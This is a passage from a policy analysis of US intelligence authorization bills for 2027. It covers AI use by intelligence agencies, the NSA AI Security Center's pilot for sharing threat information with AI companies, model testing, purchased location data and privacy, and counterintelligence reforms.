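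Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that every new duty takes time from people who are trying to keep up with China. CIA Director Ratcliffe has similarly refused to wait for a "risk-free approach." The objection has some merit. Paperwork should not delay an analyst's urgent warning to a pilot. ODNI has also lost staff, Congress is already waiting for overdue reports, and the Senate bill would repeal reporting requirements that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

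But most of the Senate's proposed requirements would not delay that analyst. Software can label a draft automatically when it produces one. The reviews and the reports on novel uses would take staff time at headquarters, but an agency could begin a new use without waiting for Congress to respond. IARPA's research would not delay operations.

Two provisions would impose delays. Section 703's ban on other departments using intelligence in their agents could last a year, or longer if the DNI missed the deadline, and it has no emergency waiver. If a military command needed an agent to sort satellite reports during a crisis, the DNI would have no obvious way to allow it. Section 709 would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed exports of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or US model weights. The committee argues that Congress already requires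 assessments for comparable exports and that a bad decision would be hard to reverse. These are reasonable grounds for delaying an export license, but they do not justify a fixed ban during a military emergency. A narrow waiver with prompt notice to Congress, like the one in section 711, would address much of the objection to section 703.

Investigators would need logs and access controls to trace and undo even a rare error, so the case for them does not depend on how often agents fail. The public evidence is not enough to establish how often AI misidentifies targets on classified systems, or whether it does so more often than human analysts. It also does not show whether planners who see an AI label check the work more carefully or soon learn to ignore the label. Agencies could test this by giving reviewers labeled and unlabeled drafts with known errors and recording how many they catch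 and how long they take. The Senate bill would require the DNI to describe the tools and the safeguards, but not to run that test or count the errors.

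## The NSA's AI Security Center and its work with AI developers

Agencies that rely on commercial AI models need the models' developers to keep foreign spies out. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center handles much of the intelligence community's part in this work. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center in September 2023. According to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*, the center would bring together the agency's AI security work, study threats to the technology, and help defense contractors and the operators of national security systems get more secure AI.

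The center has mostly published advice. It issued guidance with American and allied cyber agencies in April 2024 on deploying AI systems securely, and in May 2025 on protecting the data used to train and run them. The 2024 guidance includes advice on guarding a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

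The NSA's direct work with developers is less public. On 8 December 2026, the agency said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

### What "codify and expand" could mean

The House bill would "codify and expand the role" of the center, according to the House Intelligence Committee's summary. Congress already wrote the center into statute in section 6504 of the intelligence act for fiscal year 2025, which told it to develop guidance against attacks on AI systems and to promote secure adoption. Section 6601 of the 2026 act went further by requiring the NSA to issue and update guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by Carahsoft,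 a company that sells technology to the government.

The word "expand" could mean a few more guidance documents or a large program of testing models. The committee's summary lists no duties for the center and no expiry date, and CyberScoop and Federal News Network don't report any either.

The committee's plan for more sharing of information on AI threats and safety is just as vague, since the summary does not specify who would have to share what with whom. Requiring agencies to warn companies would place little burden on developers, but requiring companies to report to agencies would be a new form of regulation. "Safety" could also include cases where a model behaves dangerously without a foreign spy's involvement, which the Senate's proposal does not cover.

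### The Senate's three-year pilot

Section 701 of the Senate bill is much more specific. The NSA's director would have 180 days after enactment to start a three-year pilot for sharing intelligence and threat information with AI companies. The center would run the pilot.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report describes the participants as frontier developers, but the bill's definition also includes companies that only deploy or operate AI models, or that run "critical enabling infrastructure", which would presumably include data centers. It excludes any company that does not supply an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so a leading developer without such a contract could not take part, even if it were an attractive target. A participant must also be "a United States citizen", which is odd because the program is aimed at corporations. The drafters probably meant American companies,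 and Congress could easily fix the wording.

The NSA could not choose participants in a way that gave one company a commercial advantage over another, or exclude a company for its political views. Taking part would not count as government approval of a company's products. The pilot could not set standards, requirements or best practices for AI development. At least 90 days before the pilot ended, the director would have to report to the intelligence committees on whether it had worked and whether to extend it.

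### One warning, from the NSA to a company

A foreign intelligence service can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. One method is distillation, which involves asking the model many questions and using the answers to train another model. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models.

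Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign service has opened thousands of accounts with an American developer to harvest answers. The same messages mention a way into the storage system that holds the weights. Under section 701, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The NSA decides whether to warn the developer. The director "may" authorize sharing but does not have to, so the agency could stay silent to protect its source.
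2. If it goes ahead, the center prepares a version the company can use. This might include a "tear line", a part of a secret report written so that people with a lower clearance, or none, can read it. Here it could list the suspicious accounts without revealing how the NSA found them.
3. Employees with the right clearance and a need to know can see the classified details. Other engineers get only the sanitized version.
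4. The company closes the accounts, searches its logs and locks down the storage system. It may use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or mitigate this kind of malicious foreign activity.
5. It may pass the warning to another eligible AI company or to an intelligence agency. To tell anyone else, it needs the center's permission.

The last rule could cause trouble because the developer would need the NSA's agreement to share what it had learned with CISA or the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, neither of which belongs to the intelligence community. It would also need the NSA's agreement to tell a customer that the foreign service was using their stolen password.

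Clearances are another obstacle, because a company may have few cleared employees, and those few may not understand the storage system. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants leading AI companies and researchers to get faster clearances or "one-time read-ins", which give a person access to particular secrets on a single occasion. In its report, the committee also directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, an office within ODNI, to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies. The strategy would also cover university and nonprofit researchers, whom the pilot largely leaves out.

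Federal and state public-records laws would not apply to material the developer sent back, such as logs of the harvesting, and the developer would keep its trade-secret rights and legal privileges. But section 701 gives no immunity from lawsuits, so if the logs contained customers' conversations and a customer sued, the developer would need another defense.

An obvious candidate is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was written to protect companies that share technical signs of an attack. It applies more clearly to theft of model weights than to distillation, because it excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and a court might see harvesting a model's outputs through ordinary accounts as that kind of violation. The law has also been unreliable, since Congress let it lapse in October 2025 before reviving it temporarily.

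### A place to test models

Section 704 would have the center run a research test-bed, a secure computing environment where university and private researchers could study AI security at a subsidized price. Researchers could test a developer's model there before its release if the developer consented. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a similar test-bed in 2024, but the act that put the center into law did not include it.

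Researchers could publish their findings, except where the NSA had to protect classified information or a developer's proprietary information. Other federal agencies could use the test-bed if they covered the cost. The NSA would send developers guidance based on the tests, covering threats to their models and ways a foreign government might use the models for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. Developers could ignore the guidance, and the NSA would gain no power to delay a model's release.

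Section 704 directs the NSA to use, as far as it can, computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Some of those resources still exist, including a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power, but the NSA would need to work out which ones it could still use.

### Flaws the government finds first

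An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw has to choose between telling the software's maker, which can then fix it, and keeping it secret for spying. The government makes these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the two options. The risk of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017, when hackers published a Windows hacking tool they had taken from the NSA. Others soon built it into WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world.

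Section 710 would give the NSA's director 90 days to evaluate whether this process can handle flaws in AI systems. The bill counts model theft, corrupted training data and techniques for getting around a model's safety controls among these flaws. The last category could be very large, since people keep finding new wordings that get a model to break its rules, so the director would have to consider whether reporting such flaws would overwhelm developers with notices. If the flaws deserved this kind of review and the existing process was inadequate, the director would have 30 days to set up a way to handle them.

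The NSA would also have to brief Congress on the flaws that AI systems are finding in ordinary software. A secret flaw is useful to a spy agency only while nobody else knows about it. If foreign hackers with AI would find the same flaw within weeks, the case for telling the software's maker becomes much stronger, and section 710 would require the director to address this. But the NSA would be judging a process in which it has a large stake. The bill requires it to consult the CIA and the FBI, but not CISA or the Commerce Department.

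### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

The Commerce Department already has a body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release.

H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put this center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The table compares the bill's terms, as given in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with the Senate's plans for the NSA.

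| | NSA center (Senate sections 701 and 704) | Commerce center (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | With the developer's consent, on a secure test-bed | By voluntary agreement, classified or unclassified |
| Publishing results | Researchers may publish, except for classified or proprietary information | Director may publish; a company's own information needs its consent |
| Using a company's information to regulate it | No express ban | Banned for federal, state, local and tribal governments |
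| Money | No public figure | $20 million a year authorized for 2027 to 2032 |
| Expiry | Pilot ends after three years; no end date for the test-bed | Five years after enactment |

The NSA's advantage is that it knows what foreign intelligence services are doing. A tester who has seen their methods can check whether a model would help them, without revealing the methods to the developer. The NSA also employs professional hackers, who are well placed to judge whether a model's hacking skills would matter in practice. The civilian center would struggle to hire such people. Congress gave it at most $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and H.R. 9363 would let it appoint no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. Obernolte himself called $20 million a year "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he offered amendments to raise that to $100 million and to lift the cap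 on experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

The case for the Commerce center rests on trust and openness. It can publish its methods, so outside researchers can find mistakes in them. It doesn't spy, so it has no reason to keep a flaw secret for later use. Developers also have reason to be cautious about the NSA because of its record. NIST's encryption standards once included a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, and NIST withdrew it after leaked documents suggested in 2013 that the NSA had built in a weakness. An American company that sells to foreign customers may also prefer to tell them that a standards agency, rather than a spy agency, tested its model.

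Moving the work to the NSA could also waste expertise. The Commerce center has dealt with developers since 2024, and its remit covers chemical and biological weapons and economic security as well as espionage. If companies sent their models only to the NSA, the civilian staff would have less reason to stay. Civilian agencies have already lost influence elsewhere. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA had no visible part in the White House's AI security task force.

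Congress could give both the Commerce center and the NSA's center a role. H.R. 9363 requires the Commerce center to consult the intelligence community, and section 704 would let the Commerce center pay to use the NSA's test-bed. The Commerce center could sensibly lead on testing and publish what it can, while the NSA contributes secret threat information and runs the tests that depend on it. Congress would then need to relax section 701's nondisclosure rule so that companies could discuss NSA warnings with the Commerce center.

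After Anthropic delayed releasing a model because of its hacking ability, Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argued for a dedicated center to pool information on AI threats. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader House draft would have the Commerce center certify the outside auditors of large AI developers. That would give the center a role closer to a regulator's, which could make companies warier of volunteering their models.

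### The June 2026 executive order

While Congress considered these bills, the president issued a June 2026 executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the NSA took a key role and that its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part.

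The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but events that month made it less convincing to call the arrangement voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice.

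This complicates the argument for a civilian tester because the department that forced the withdrawal also houses the Commerce center. H.R. 9363 offers a partial answer. Its ban on using a company's information to regulate related activities could stop officials from basing an export order on what the company told the testers, though they could still act on information from other sources. The Senate's provisions for the NSA contain no such ban.

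Concern about secrecy became more concrete in December, when Reuters reported, in articles carried by The Straits Times, that the NSA was weighing broad restrictions on cryptography research and that AI companies had paused work in the field under pressure from the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

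The NSA can have good reasons for such a request. If an AI system finds a weakness in encryption that banks and armies use, publishing it before they can switch to something safer would help thieves and spies. The NSA has the cryptographers to judge that danger. But a company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse, and outsiders who don't know about the request cannot judge whether it is justified. The Senate pilot's ban on setting requirements would not help, because it applies only to the pilot's own channels for sharing information. Congress could require the NSA to put any request to halt research in writing and notify the intelligence committees within days.

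## Open-source intelligence and purchased data: coordination and privacy

Intelligence agencies learn a great deal from openly available material. During the Second World War the US government monitored and translated foreign radio broadcasts, and the CIA later ran that service for decades. Analysts now also use local newspapers, social media, company registers, ship-tracking signals and commercial satellite images. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, anyone could follow much of the military buildup through satellite images and bystanders' videos of trains carrying tanks.

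The work usually starts with a question, such as whether a brigade has left its base. A collection manager decides which sources could answer it, such as a spy satellite, an intercepted call, a human source or public material. If public material looks promising, staff gather posts and images, work out when and where each was made, and compare them with other evidence. The finding is often unclassified, so the government can share it with allies or publish it without exposing a spy.

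Purchased data differs from a video posted online because most of the people it describes did not choose to publish it. Someone who checks a weather app, for example, may not know that a data broker will sell a log of the phone's movements. The broker's files also cover millions of people, so an agency that wants to follow a few foreign officers acquires records about many others.

Legal definitions can blur this difference. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), H.R. 5167, defined "publicly available information" to include anything the public could get by subscription or purchase. A broker's log of phone locations could therefore count as public. The bill's definition of commercially available information also covered data that companies sell only to governments.

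### Buying the same data twice

The House Intelligence Committee is mainly concerned with how the agencies manage open-source intelligence (OSINT), though its summary does not give an example of agencies buying the same data twice or estimate the waste.

Some outside evidence supports the complaint. In a report that ODNI released in June 2023, a panel of senior advisers to the DNI found that the agencies were acquiring a large amount of commercial data and recommended that they catalog what they had. Without a catalog, an agency cannot easily tell whether another agency already holds a dataset, and nobody can add up the cost for Congress.

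Still, agencies sometimes have good reason to buy the same data twice. A license may forbid the first agency from sharing, or an agency may buy separately so that fewer people learn what interests it. H.R. 5167 would have required defense intelligence agencies to check whether another defense agency could already supply the data. But a senior Pentagon official could have approved a second purchase to test a vendor's quality, examine a sample, protect an operation or avoid significant harm to national security. The official would then have had 30 days to notify Congress.

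### What the House bill would change

The committee's summary and press coverage only outline the 2027 bill's provisions on open-source intelligence (OSINT). The clearest is a budget provision that, according to Federal News Network, would require the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress specific figures on OSINT investment. These would include the number of full-time equivalent civilian and military staff working on OSINT, by program and across the intelligence community. Two people who each spend half their time on OSINT count as one full-time equivalent.

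These figures would answer the committee's question about spending if agencies count it the same way. An agency might pay for one license for software that searches news sites, phone records and its own secret files. If one agency reports the full price of such a license as OSINT and another reports a third of it, the totals will look precise but won't reliably show how much agencies spend on OSINT.

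The bill would also bring OSINT into collection planning and require an evaluation of how AI could help with that planning. A collection manager who sees only secret sources may use a scarce satellite pass to photograph a bridge that a local television station filmed the day before. An AI system could first search public material in many languages and suggest which questions still need a satellite. But planted or recycled videos could lead it to wrong answers, so a useful evaluation would measure how often this happens as well as the time saved.

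The committee also wants to strengthen the OSINT workforce and evaluate "services of common concern", which one agency provides for the others. For example, one agency could negotiate a data license that all 18 can use. In 2025, ODNI was already planning a shared portal for buying and searching commercial data. A shared license would probably cost more than a single agency's but less than 18 separate ones. It would also give many more analysts access to the same records, which would help agencies coordinate but raise privacy concerns.

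### The reforms that disappeared in 2025

The House committee proposed much more detailed provisions the year before. H.R. 5167 devoted an 11-section title to open-source intelligence. It would have required the DNI to name officials responsible for six areas, including training, tools and data acquisition, although one person could cover several. Another official would have had to oversee purchases of commercial data, prevent unnecessary duplicates and write common specifications for vendors.

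Agency heads would also have needed the DNI's approval to move more than a set amount out of OSINT. Financial officers would have audited OSINT spending, and every agency would have briefed Congress each quarter on its purchases of commercial data. The bill would have withheld 2 percent of ODNI's main account until the DNI completed a plan and policy updates that Congress had ordered in the fiscal 2024 act. Two percent of the $674.5 million that the bill publicly authorized for the account is about $13.5 million.

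| Subject | H.R. 5167 (fiscal 2026) | House bill for 2027, from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and staff figures | Required for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 | Required |
| Coordination | Named officials for six areas and for data purchases | Less duplication and more sharing; no named officials described |
| Control of funds | DNI approves larger shifts out of OSINT | None described |
| Checks on purchases | Annual audits and quarterly briefings | New reporting, without published details |
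| Training | One mandatory course for collectors | "Workforce development" |
| AI | Nothing in the OSINT title | Evaluation of AI in collection planning |
| Americans' data | Agencies delete what they collect incidentally | None described |

The staff-count requirement that Federal News Network describes matches H.R. 5167 almost word for word, so the committee probably reused at least that part.

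Neither committee has published a reason for dropping the reforms. The two committees negotiated the final act, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* does not mention open-source intelligence. There was also little time for a public argument, because the final act became law 20 days after the House Intelligence Committee filed the report on its bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), on 28 November 2025.

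A likely explanation is that the reforms gave ODNI more to do just as its leaders and many senators wanted it to do less. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, announced plans to cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent. Agencies that buy their own data also had reason to oppose giving the DNI a say in their OSINT budgets. Both explanations are inferences, but they would account for why the committee seems to have kept budget tables and evaluations in its 2027 bill, since these need fewer new officials and take less power from the agencies. The Senate's 2027 bill has no section on OSINT, so the House would again have to persuade the Senate in negotiations.

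### When a purchase replaces a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a wireless carrier. The majority was troubled by how much such a record reveals, including visits to doctors, churches and lovers. The case did not involve data that the government buys. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data.

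The agencies' position has some merit. Brokers will sell the same records to an advertiser or a hedge fund, and it would be odd to bar only the US government from buying them. Most intelligence targets are foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement does not protect. App data is also incomplete because many apps record a location only while someone is using them.

But a purchased log can be as revealing as a carrier's, and is often more precise, because GPS can locate a phone to within a few meters. Brokers usually label the log with an advertising number instead of a name, but this offers little protection. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Anyone who knows where a phone is kept overnight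 can usually find a name in property records.

That last step takes much less work with AI. An analyst once had to write a query, sort the results and look up each address, so following thousands of people took thousands of hours. A language model with access to the right databases can do most of this from a request in ordinary English. Staff time used to limit how many people an agency could examine, even where the law did not. AI is now removing that limit, and the House bill would pay for more of these models.

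Congress could require agencies to get a warrant either to buy the data or to search it for an American's information. Requiring a warrant for the purchase would in practice ban buying most bulk datasets that include Americans, because no agency could show a court good reason to suspect millions of people. If agencies needed a warrant only to search for Americans, they could keep using the data against foreign targets, but Americans would have to trust them to recognize which phones belonged to Americans. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying many such records about Americans without a court order. The Senate did not pass it. Public accounts of the 2027 intelligence bill do not describe either kind of rule.

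### Wyden's amendment on contractors

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has pressed the agencies about purchased data for years. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, he proposed an amendment to stop intelligence contractors and subcontractors from collecting and selling certain location data. It failed 8 to 9. According to the committee, all nine Republicans voted against it, and the seven Democrats and Angus King, an independent from Maine, voted for it.

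In his minority views at the end of the committee's report, Wyden argues on counterintelligence grounds and does not mention warrants. He writes that a company that wants to work for the agencies should not also be "a data broker selling the location data of intelligence officers." He adds that the previous year's bill contained the provision and that leaving it out ignores a real vulnerability.

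The danger he describes is well documented. In 2024 German and American journalists analyzed 3.6 billion phone locations that a US broker had supplied as a free sample. They could follow phones from sensitive American military and intelligence sites in Germany to homes, schools and brothels. A foreign spy service could use the same records to identify officers and find ways to blackmail them. A 2024 law bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries or companies they control, but a spy service can still get the data through a buyer in another country.

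The amendment would have stopped only some of the sellers, because brokers without intelligence contracts could have kept selling. Depending on which data it covered, it could also have created problems for large technology companies that hold intelligence contracts and handle location data in their ordinary business. The Republicans who voted no did not explain their votes in the report. Five of them, including the chairman, Tom Cotton, wrote separately to praise section 506, which would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting any information on Americans. That privacy rule is much stricter than Wyden's, but it would not apply to the department's immigration agencies, which have also bought phone-location data.

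### One phone's journey from broker to analyst

An American engineer with a weather app on her phone spends a week working near a foreign naval base. The DIA buys phone location data covering the base to learn when its sailors come and go, and the data includes her phone.

1. **The app passes on her location.** It sends her coordinates and advertising number to a broker, relying on a consent screen she barely read. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against several brokers for selling sensitive locations without proper consent, but its 2024 order against the broker Gravy Analytics made exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Public accounts of the House bill do not describe any change at this stage. Wyden's amendment might have applied here if the broker was an intelligence contractor.
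2. **The agency decides to buy.** No court is involved. The agency follows Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection, and its own procedures on information about Americans. A framework that ODNI issued in May 2024 also tells agencies to weigh the need for sensitive commercial data against the privacy risks. The DNI can rewrite that framework without asking Congress. Under the House bill, the cost should appear in the OSINT figures sent to Congress, and better coordination might reveal that another agency already has the data.
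3. **The agency stores the data.** In 2021 the DIA said that it moved location points inside the United States to a separate database. Defense Department rules let an agency hold incidentally collected records about Americans for up to five years, and sometimes much longer, while it decides whether it may keep them permanently. Public accounts do not describe a new limit in the House bill.
4. **An analyst searches it.** The engineer's phone flies home to Virginia, and the analyst wonders whether she is a spy. In 2021 the DIA said that searching its US database required approval from its lawyers, its compliance office and senior leaders, and that it had given permission five times in two and a half years. This is a meaningful check, but the agency polices itself. The House bill would encourage the agencies to use AI on open-source material, and public accounts mention no new approval for searches.
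5. **The agency shares what it finds.** Other agencies can receive information about her if their own procedures allow it. The House bill's push for more sharing would make it easier for them to discover that the dataset exists.

Section 607 of H.R. 5167 would have applied at the third step. It would have required every agency to purge publicly or commercially available information about Americans that it collected incidentally. The rule had no deadline. It also had no exceptions, so an agency might have had to delete a news story about a foreign minister because it also named an American reporter. The rule might not have protected the engineer, because the bill did not define "incidentally" and the DIA could have argued that it deliberately bought the whole dataset, including her records. A workable version would define the term, set a deadline, explicitly cover bulk purchases, and exempt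 ordinary published material.

### Satellite images that anyone can buy

Commercial satellite images are also purchased data, though they show buildings and ships more readily than individuals. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the government's spy satellites, buys most of these images for the intelligence agencies and the military. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) decides which images those users need and interprets the images.

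The Senate Intelligence Committee says this division of labor works poorly. In its view, the NRO's main imagery contract, which is meant to meet these needs through 2032, does not match the NGA's requirements closely enough. The committee blames the mismatch for friction between the two agencies and for shortfalls in the basic images that support maps and other products. It has also long worried about low funding. It directs both agencies to report quarterly through fiscal 2027 on bringing their commercial offices closer together.

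The House bill would address the same problem by "directing commercial remote sensing requirements", in the words of the House Intelligence Committee. It is not clear from public accounts who would direct whom. H.R. 5167 was more specific and would have let the NRO buy imagery for civilian agencies as well as for intelligence and defense.

A more contentious House provision would "enforce restrictions" on satellite companies with government contracts showing the public sensitive images that could harm national security. The word "enforce" could mean creating new limits or policing existing ones. The Commerce Department already licenses American imaging satellites and can restrict what they collect or distribute for security reasons. The government can also limit access by buying exclusive rights to images, as the NGA's predecessor did in October 2001 with the Ikonos satellite's images of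 Afghanistan. That purchase kept them from the press during the opening weeks of the war.

The case for limits is strongest for recent images of American forces. An enemy with few satellites could use a new image of an airfield to choose which aircraft to hit. Delaying the image's release by a few days would make it much less useful to the enemy, and the public could still see it eventually.

The objection to blocking these images is that they let outsiders check what governments tell them. In April 2022, satellite images showed that bodies had lain in the streets of Bucha, Ukraine, while Russian troops still held the town, which contradicted Moscow's claim that the scene was staged after they left. In 2021, independent researchers used commercial images to find more than 100 new missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. American broadcasters argued in the 1990s that government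 power to block such images amounts to censorship before publication, which US courts rarely allow. Companies would also object, because foreign customers may switch to European or Chinese suppliers if Washington can cut off an American one.

A rule limited to contractors would still cover most of the American satellite imagery market. BlackSky, Maxar and Planet, which won the NRO's main imagery contracts in 2022, have also been important suppliers to journalists and researchers. The rule's effect would therefore depend largely on who decides that an image is sensitive, how long the restriction lasts and whether a company can appeal. A short delay for images of current military operations, with a written reason and notice to Congress, would be much easier to defend than an open-ended power to withhold any image an official considers harmful.

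## Counterintelligence reforms and restrictions on foreign ties

The FBI usually investigates suspected foreign spies inside the United States. Its agents watch suspected foreign intelligence officers, try to recruit some of them, and build cases for prosecutors. The CIA handles counterintelligence abroad, the armed services have their own investigators, and the Department of Energy places counterintelligence officers at its laboratories. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of ODNI, writes the national counterintelligence strategy and warns companies, universities and local governments about spying, but it does not run investigations.

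The House Intelligence Committee considers this arrangement a failure, and its summary cites "failures of the U.S. counterintelligence posture" to stop foreign intelligence services inside the United States before they do damage. The summary mentions no cases, but several fit the complaint. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994, partly because the CIA and the FBI shared information poorly. Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, worked secretly for Cuba for about four decades until his arrest in 2023. In 2024 officials revealed that Chinese hackers had penetrated deep into American telephone companies.

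These cases show that detection is slow, but they are weaker evidence about who should be in charge. Congress responded to the Ames case by requiring agencies to tell the FBI immediately about suspected leaks to foreign powers, yet Rocha went undetected for almost 30 more years.

### The 2025 plan to put one official in charge

The House Intelligence Committee (2025) promised "long-overdue reform" in its bill for fiscal year 2026. Title III of that bill, H.R. 5167, would have created a National Counterintelligence Center within ODNI, with a Senate-confirmed director. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published, the director could:

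- order any intelligence agency to carry out a counterintelligence activity, or to get the director's agreement before starting one
- see all the agencies' counterintelligence information, including files from open investigations
- set the annual budget of a new National Counterintelligence Program.

Agencies would also have had to notify the director promptly of every new counterintelligence investigation and every planned arrest.

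Suppose the FBI wanted to arrest a contractor who was selling documents to a Russian officer, while the CIA was feeding the same officer false information. The center's director could have made the FBI wait, which might have saved the CIA's operation. But the contractor could have used the delay to copy more documents or leave the country.

The bill protected the attorney general's power to prosecute but did not similarly protect the FBI's power to investigate, so a director could have blocked some investigations by withholding agreement. That would be most troubling if the suspect had political allies, because the director would have reported to the DNI, a political appointee. The FBI's director is also a political appointee, so leaving the power with the FBI does not remove the danger.

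In a letter to Congress that news organizations reported on in October 2025, the FBI objected that the plan would move decisions to people who did not work on operations and knew less about particular threats. The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed nearly the opposite of the House plan. Section 406 of its bill, S. 2342, would have moved the NCSC out of ODNI and into the FBI.

Congress did neither. The final intelligence act, Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), left the NCSC in ODNI. It kept one politically sensitive House proposal, which requires the FBI to notify Congress about counterintelligence investigations of people who hold or seek federal office. Crawford welcomed that provision in a House Intelligence Committee statement but added, "we still have work to do."

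### What the 2027 bill keeps

The committee now promises "iterative progress." Its summary lists better training and resources for the counterintelligence workforce, a reassessment of whether existing programs work, and better ways to find and disrupt foreign intelligence officers. The last item resembles a duty in H.R. 5167, which would have had a new center build one shared database of foreign intelligence threats. The summary does not mention a new center or a power to direct the FBI.

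A review of existing programs could be valuable, but arrests are a poor measure of their success. A good program may deter a spy without anyone noticing, and an arrest may have little to do with the program. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents who had spied for Moscow on and off since 1979, only after paying a Russian source for a file about him. Reviewers would learn more by asking how long each known spy went undetected and what exposed them.

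Investigators had earlier spent years wrongly suspecting a CIA officer, Brian Kelley, of Hanssen's crimes. That history gives some support to an amendment from Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican. According to his office's *Rep. Ronny Jackson Advances Key National Security Provisions*, the amendment would have the intelligence community inspector general audit how the CIA's counterintelligence and security offices conduct internal investigations.

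The bill would also strengthen the NCSC's work with states and localities. Foreign intelligence services court governors and mayors, and hackers attack water systems and county offices, but few local officials have security clearances. CyberScoop describes a pilot in which ODNI, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and others would give monthly unclassified briefings on cyber threats to one state chosen by ODNI. After a year, ODNI would report on whether to offer the briefings more widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would separately assess current information sharing, including the obstacles that clearance requirements create.

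One state is a very small sample. If ODNI picked one with a large cybersecurity staff, the results would be little help in judging how useful the briefings would be to a state with nobody to act on them.

### What the FBI spends on catching spies

The FBI's public budget puts counterterrorism and counterintelligence in the same category, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to each. The committee wants to "enforce budget accountability measures" that separate them. This fits the bill's wider demand for a "full, complete, and accurate cost" of every program, as quoted by Federal News Network.

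The FBI's counterintelligence spending is hard to separate from its counterterrorism spending. The same surveillance team may follow a suspected bomber one week and a Chinese intelligence officer the next, and the squads working those cases share computers and translators. The FBI could divide the shared costs by recorded hours, number of cases or a fixed formula, but each method would give a different total. Congress would need several years of figures calculated the same way before it could rely on a trend.

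In late 2025 the FBI had assigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, according to data that Senator Mark Warner released. Separate accounts would help Congress see whether such a shift took resources away from catching spies. They would not prevent the shift, and the committee rejected Krishnamoorthi's amendment on how the FBI may use intelligence money.

### Laboratories that admit visitors from China, Russia or Iran

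The committee describes each restriction on foreign ties in a single sentence and mentions no waivers. Separate bills from two committee members contain fuller wording, which the committee may have changed.

The broadest restriction applies to the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to particle physics and which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. A laboratory could receive National Intelligence Program money only if it kept out every foreigner "from a country of concern", a category that includes China, Russia and Iran. The summary does not say whether "from" refers to citizenship, birthplace or residence, or whether the rule covers permanent US residents.

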